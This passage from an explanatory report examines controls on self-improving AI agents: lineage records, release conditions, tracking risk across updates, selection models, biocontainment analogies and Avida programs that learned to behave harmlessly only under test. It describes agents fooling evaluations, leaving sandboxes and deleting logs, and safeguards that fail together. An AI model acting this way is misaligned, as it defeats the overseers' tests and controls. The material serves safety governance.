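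Rollback means returning to an earlier version, so the company must have kept one. It must also know what else to remove. Suppose an agent saves a harmful skill on Monday, writes two new skills based on it on Tuesday, and shares one of them with another agent on Wednesday. Deleting Monday's skill leaves both descendants in use. A lineage record that lists the source of every skill would let the company find all three.

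Rana and Singh want developers of high-impact agents to keep such records for prompts, memories, tool libraries, reward models and the settings of each release. Their list also includes adapters, which are small add-ons that change a model's behaviour, and merges, which combine the weights of several models. Following Müller's group, they treat all of these as genetic material, because each can carry a trait from one version to the next.

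### Rana and Singh's assessment

These controls take effort, so a company needs to know which systems require them. Rana and Singh argue that current AI rules focus mostly on a system's intended use and abilities, and can miss the point at which the system becomes a population of agents that persist, change and undergo selection. The table applies the five properties in their assessment to a coding agent that writes its own skills and keeps the ones that help.

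| Property | Does the coding agent have it? | What would increase the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Creating copies | No, because staff start every copy | Permission to rent servers and start copies |
| Features that persist | Yes, its skill library | Training new models on its work |
| A source of variation | Yes, it rewrites its skills | Permission to rewrite its own scaffold |
| Selection | Yes, it keeps skills that help it pass tests | Keeping whichever agents earn the most money |
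| Access to an environment | Partly, through the company's code and internal systems | An open internet connection or payment details |

The agent clearly has three of the five properties and partly has a fourth. Rana and Singh don't say how many are enough to require controls, or how to weigh them against each other.

The answer also depends on what the company counts as a copy. If ten agents share one skill library, a harmful skill can reach all of them without any agent copying itself, so the company should assess the library as well as the agents.

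Rana and Singh propose six conditions for release:

- The agent can't obtain cloud computers by itself.
- It can't put itself into use without supervision.
- Its developers sign each variant and can revoke it.
- It runs in a sandbox.
- An independent system logs its high-risk tool calls.
- It passes shutdown tests, which the developers specify in advance and which include unfamiliar situations.

For the coding agent, the third condition means signing each version of the skill library. To test the last condition, the company could order the agent to stop just before it finishes a long task, then check that it has stopped and left nothing running. The test should include kinds of work the agent hasn't done before, because it may have learned to stop only in familiar situations.

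These conditions are practical, but Rana and Singh call them "thresholds" without giving numbers, such as how many shutdown tests an agent must pass. Their proposal is a short commentary with no data, so it can't show whether the conditions would catch dangerous systems or burden harmless ones.

### Measuring risk across versions

A release test covers only one version of an agent, and an agent that keeps learning will soon differ from the version tested. Gong and colleagues propose measuring risk in four ways, which they call states, accepted updates, trajectories and lineages. A company could measure risk using, for example, 200 tests that tempt its coding agent to bypass a permission.

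**States.** The company tests one version of the agent. It bypasses the permission in 2 of the 200 tests, a risk of 1%.

**Accepted updates.** The company compares the versions before and after a change:

change in risk = risk of the new version − risk of the old version

Both measurements must use the same test conditions and evaluator, so that evaluator drift doesn't distort the comparison. If the new version bypasses the permission in 3 tests, the risk has risen by 0.5 percentage points.

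The company follows the agent through many updates, which can reveal a decline that comparing each version only with the previous one would miss. A rule that rejects any update adding more than one percentage point of risk would accept an update that raises the risk from 1% to 1.5%, but ten such updates raise it to 6%. With only 200 tests, the difference between 2 and 3 failures could easily be chance, but the difference between 2 and 12 probably isn't.

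The company traces the skill to every agent, tool and model that used it. Gong and colleagues suggest recording how many descendants show the problem, how many generations it has passed through, and how long it took to appear. Untested descendants need a separate category from those that passed a test. The same fault in two agents doesn't prove that one passed it to the other, since both may have learned it from the same source.

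To test whether a harmful effect persists, Gong and colleagues suggest giving an agent a harmful input, letting it learn for a while, then removing the input but keeping everything the agent has saved. If the agent still misbehaves, it has retained the effect. After repairing the agent, researchers should let it continue learning, because the fault may return.

#### Four principles of governance

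Gong and colleagues also recommend four controls on updates. The first is a boundary around what the system may modify, enforced by something it can't override. For example, the coding agent may propose a skill but can't change the security tests or give itself more permissions. Ganesan's kernel is one such boundary.

The second is to keep each update separate from the working system until it has passed its tests. The tests have to cover combinations of updates, since the ability to find passwords and the ability to open locked files may be more dangerous together than alone.

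The third measure is to separate the power to approve an update from the power to propose it. Using a different language model as the judge isn't enough, because two models with similar training may miss the same problems. An update that would change the judge or the approval process needs approval from an authority that the update can't alter.

The last measure is to keep lineage records that allow recovery. Gong and colleagues recommend isolating or retesting the descendants of a harmful update while preserving useful abilities where possible. If the records are incomplete, nobody can be sure the recovery is complete.

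All four should be stricter the more widely an update could spread and the longer its effects would last. A new skill for formatting reports might need only automatic tests, while a new procedure for accepting skills needs much stronger checks because it affects every later skill. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that existing methods provide only partial evidence and control.

### Complete central control

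Müller, Steels and Szathmáry ask for much more than this. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they want the reproduction of AI systems to remain under centralised human control that is "absolute and complete". They argue that under any weaker control, selection will most strongly favour traits that help a system escape it.

Eiben and colleagues proposed a central facility for evolving robots, which would be a similar form of control and could also cap the number of new robots per day. Such control is plausible for robots because they need parts and assembly, but anyone with a suitable computer can copy a program in seconds.

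Open-weight models make complete control especially difficult because anyone can download the weights. Liu and colleagues evolved their coding agents with such a model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The run on the Polyglot exercises took about 40 hours on eight Nvidia H100 processors, which many companies and universities could afford. The scaffold also worked with models from another developer, DeepSeek, so restricting one model would not have stopped people from using the scaffold.

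Ganesan's project was even smaller. One independent researcher ran it with a laptop and a cloud account, and spent about $180 on language models for fourteen problems. But the agents used Claude, whose weights Anthropic doesn't release, so Anthropic could have cut off their access. Nobody can cut off access to an open-weight model running on a private computer.

Controlling the reproduction of all AI systems is not feasible at present, because nobody can recall the copies people have already downloaded. Governments could still regulate closed models and large data centres, but this wouldn't give them complete control.

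#### How imperfect control affects selection

Imperfect control can still work if it keeps the average number of successors per copy below one. However, a variant may evade the controls well enough to leave more than one on average.

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models this kind of selection. Without any control, a self-directed AI, which puts its own replication first, leaves m copies. People who detect it reduce this number by a share π. An aligned AI avoids the penalty but gives up a share c by behaving as people want:

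copies of a self-directed AI = m(1 − π)

copies of an aligned AI = m(1 − c)

The aligned AI spreads faster if the penalty π is larger than c. With m = 2, π = 0.6 and c = 0.1, the aligned AI leaves 1.8 copies and the self-directed one leaves 0.8, so the self-directed lineage dies out even though the penalty is far from total.

The paper also includes types it calls "display" and "escape". Such types matter because imperfect control can favour evasion, as Müller's group fears. Suppose a third AI can fool the evaluation without being aligned, and that doing so reduces its copying by a share of only 0.05. It leaves 1.9 copies and outgrows the aligned AI. A larger penalty wouldn't help, because the third AI never incurs it. A better evaluation would help if fooling it reduced copying by a share of more than 0.1.

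### How biologists contain engineered microbes

Biologists have faced a similar problem with genetically engineered microbes, which multiply, mutate and can't be retrieved once they are released into the environment. *Biocontainment efficacy redefined* describes two main safeguards. One makes a microbe depend on a rare nutrient that people have to supply. The other is a kill switch, a set of genes that kills the microbe when it leaves its permitted surroundings. According to the commentary, an escape rate of zero may be impossible to achieve or prove.

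The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) suggests an escape rate below one cell in 100 million, or 10⁻⁸. According to *Engineering stringent genetic biocontainment of yeast with a protein stability switch*, a single millilitre of dense culture can easily contain that many cells, so the limit is too weak for industrial use. At this rate, 100 millilitres, or ten billion cells, would produce 100 escapees:

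10¹⁰ × 10⁻⁸ = 100

Suppose each cell has two safeguards that fail independently, each at a rate of 10⁻⁸. A cell escapes only if both fail, so the combined rate is 10⁻⁸ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁻¹⁶. The expected number of escapees falls to

10¹⁰ × 10⁻¹⁶ = 10⁻⁶

This is about one escape in a million such cultures. Such a low rate would be hard to confirm by experiment, because it would take at least 10¹⁶ cells, or about 100,000 litres of dense culture. Confidence in it therefore rests mostly on the assumption of independence.

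Combinations of safeguards can still work very well in practice. *Programming Next‐Generation Synthetic Biosensors by Genetic Circuit Design* reports a bacterial system with several safeguards and a measured escape rate below 1.3 × 10⁻¹². The system still worked after the bacteria had grown for 14 days.

#### Safeguards that selection removes

A cell's kill switch can fail because it slows the cell's growth. *Genetically stable kill-switch using “demon and angel” expression construct of essential genes* explains that the switch leaks small amounts of toxin even when it is off. A mutant that has lost the switch therefore grows faster and can take over the culture before any cell has escaped.

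The same thing could happen in the sorting company's search. Suppose every variant must check that it is running on the company's network, which takes a tenth of a second. A variant that loses the check runs faster, so selection by speed favours it. The company can prevent this by putting the check in code that the search can't change, or by rejecting variants that lack it.

Software that needs a closed language model to work is like a microbe that depends on a supplied nutrient. The model's supplier can stop the software by cutting off access, so the software doesn't have to destroy itself. This safeguard fails if the software finds a substitute, such as an open-weight model. Similarly, microbes may escape into surroundings that are rich in the nutrient, and *Diagnosing and engineering gut microbiomes* warns that genes from other organisms may remove the dependence.

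### When two safeguards fail together

Multiplying the failure rates of two safeguards is valid only if one failing doesn't make the other more likely to fail. *Reprogramming secretion systems in Klebsiella quasipneumoniae* warns against multiplying rates measured in different microbes and with different tests. *Engineered live biotherapeutic products* recommends looking for conditions that could rescue an escaped microbe, and for causes that could disable several safeguards at once, before choosing safeguards.

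Selection can undermine the calculation even when mutations are random. Suppose the kill switch burdens the cells, and 1% of the ten billion have lost it by the time of a spill. Only their need for the nutrient then holds back these 100 million cells. At a failure rate of 10⁻⁸, one of them is expected to escape, a million times the number originally calculated.

Directed variation is a more serious problem. A random mutation that breaks one safeguard doesn't make a second break more likely, but a language model can read the code of both and remove them in one edit. An agent that has obtained an administrator's password may be able to leave its sandbox and also delete the log of what it did. The correct formula is:

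chance that both fail = chance that the first fails × chance that the second fails once the first has

If the second chance is one in ten instead of one in 100 million, the combined chance is one in a billion, and ten billion trials would produce ten escapes.

Even the rate for a single safeguard may not carry over to agents. A sandbox that stops nearly all random programs may not stop an agent that searches for a weakness in it. Copies of an agent also share its abilities, so their attempts to escape aren't independent trials. If one copy can find a way out, many others probably can too.

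Several safeguards are still better than one, but they should fail for different reasons. Two filters that use the same language model add little protection, as do two locks that open with the same password. The company gains more from combining a network block on separate equipment, a log the agent can't write to, and a person who approves releases without relying on the agent's report.

### Organisms that recognised the test

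Experiments by Charles Ofria with self-copying programs showed a further weakness of screening variants before they can spread. The programs ran in Avida, a simulated world similar to Tierra. Programs that performed certain tasks ran faster and so copied themselves faster. Ofria wanted to study how the programs adapted to frequent mutations, so he tried to keep them from also evolving to copy themselves faster.

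According to Lehman and colleagues, he paused the system after every mutation and measured how fast the mutant copied itself in a separate test environment. He deleted any mutant that copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed level at first, as he expected, but then began to rise.

The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the programs evolved to stop copying themselves when they received them, so they appeared harmless during the test. Back in the main population, they performed the tasks and copied themselves quickly. Mutants that happened to stop when they received the test inputs survived, while other fast mutants didn't, so the behaviour evolved without the programs having any awareness of the test.

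Ofria then gave the test the same random mix of inputs as the main environment. This helped, but the programs began to perform the tasks only some of the time. A program that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test and could still copy itself faster afterwards.

Repeating the test would have caught most of those programs, since the chance of passing ten independent tests would be about one in 1,000. But a program that performed the tasks only 1% of the time would have a 90% chance of passing all ten. Missing such a program may not matter much in Avida, where it would gain little speed, but 1% would be far too often if the rare behaviour were leaking private data.

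Ofria finally succeeded by tracking copying rates along each lineage in the main population and deleting any program that copied itself faster than its ancestors had. This measured copying where it happened, so programs no longer benefited from behaving differently in a test.

The company could likewise monitor its agents during real work and compare them with earlier versions. Ofria could safely let a fast program run in the main population before deleting it, because it could affect nothing outside Avida. But an agent that handles real accounts may do damage the first time it misbehaves, so the company also has to block dangerous actions before the agent completes them.
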